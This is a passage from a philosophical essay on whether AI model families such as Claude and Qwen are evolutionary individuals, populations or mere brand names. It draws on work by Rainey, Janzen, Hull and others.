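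For selection to act on a human family and its AI as a unit, there would need to be lasting differences between families' AI systems. Today, parents and children who use Claude can all switch to the newest release, which removes any difference between households' models. Saved memories and settings might pass from parent to child, but the weights would not. A developer could also redesign the AI part many times before selection had acted once on the human part, since one release every ten weeks would mean about 130 releases in a 25-year human generation.

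Businesses could reproduce sooner than model families. Rainey notes that businesses vary and compete but don't ordinarily have offspring. If AI agents stored a company's routines and knowledge, its owners could copy the agents to a new site and recruit people to work with them. Schönfeldt develops this possibility in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, a preliminary theoretical analysis. Few organizations replicate now because training staff and transferring a company's structure are expensive, but cheap copies of experienced agents could make replication more common.

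Even so, competing businesses could all use Fable 5.2. The inherited differences between the businesses would then be in their agents' instructions and memories, and the Claude family would be a shared resource rather than an evolutionary individual.

Rainey treats all this as speculative. Rainey's paper sets out how to recognize such a transition but doesn't predict one, according to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026). A new evolutionary individual also wouldn't necessarily have a mind of its own. Shi (2026) argues in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that a human and AI composite would need further organization to be a cognitive individual.

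### The reply from open models

Rainey overlooks open models in describing current AI as non-replicating. Qwen's derivatives have parents by definition, they resemble those parents, and people make further derivatives from some of them. Such models can form a Darwinian population, as Dalla Riva argues.

Rainey could answer that people do the copying, so the models are not independent lineages of the kind the second route requires. But given Rainey's own work on scaffolding, dependence on people is a weak reason to deny that models reproduce. The bacterial mats depend on reeds, and the communities in the experiment depended on researchers with pipettes. In the 2023 paper, Rainey also wrote that reproducing AI devices requires "nothing more than transference of algorithms" to the devices that children receive. *Self-Replicating Language Models* adds that no known organism reproduces entirely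 by itself. Humans, for example, need a mate and amino acids that their bodies can't make.

The reply is therefore convincing for open derivatives. It is of little use for Claude, because nobody outside Anthropic can tell which releases have parent models. It also implies only that each derivative is an individual, which leaves open whether the family is one. Similarly, a bacterium in a flask is a Darwinian individual, but this doesn't make all the descendants of one cell a larger individual.

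The members of the Qwen tree vary, attract different numbers of developers and pass on their differences. Someone who agreed with Janzen might call the tree one scattered individual, like a clone of aphids, but that would hide these features, which make the tree interesting. Janzen's view works for running copies because they lack these features.

### A brand name over several processes

A family that is not an individual in the stricter senses could still be a population. If its members compete mainly with models from other families, however, the family name doesn't mark the boundary of a population either. "Claude" and "Qwen" may then be brand names that cover several different processes.

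For Claude, these processes include copying one set of weights onto many machines, developing new releases, revising a constitution and running a company. For Qwen, they also include the work of thousands of outsiders who modify the models. Each process has its own units and kind of continuity. For example, a company can replace every weight or rewrite its specification without changing the other.

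The names don't follow any one of these processes. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have different names but the same weights. Composer 2 descends from Kimi K2.5, but Cursor sells it under its own brand. If Anthropic bought another company's model and released it as the next Claude, the line of weights would end, though customers might notice little interruption. If Anthropic gave the next Fable model a new family name, the same line of weights would continue under a new brand.

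The boundaries of a model family are blurry in a different way from those of organisms, because a company can change what belongs to the family by changing a label. Botanists disagree about how to count aspens, and lichens are partnerships between fungi and algae that are hard to classify as one organism or two. But these disagreements are about how to divide up processes of growth and reproduction that biologists can observe, and nobody concludes that aspens and lichens are only names.

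A better objection is that the name has effects. If one Claude model caused a scandal, customers might avoid the others, including models with unrelated weights. A good reputation could help a new release before anyone had tested it. The brand therefore links its members' success, which is part of sharing a fate.

A model family's reputation can influence which models people choose, as a car brand's can, so an explanation of those choices should include the family name alongside the models' own traits. But a shared reputation isn't heredity, because it can help two models equally without making them alike or making one the parent of the other.

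If an individual has to be a unit of selection, "neither" is therefore the best description of a whole family, though Claude is still a historical individual in Hull's sense. That description could become wrong if open families regularly founded new ones. If the models in each family also came to depend on one another, and took over from developers in keeping their successors alike, the family would begin to meet Michod's and Clarke's standards too.
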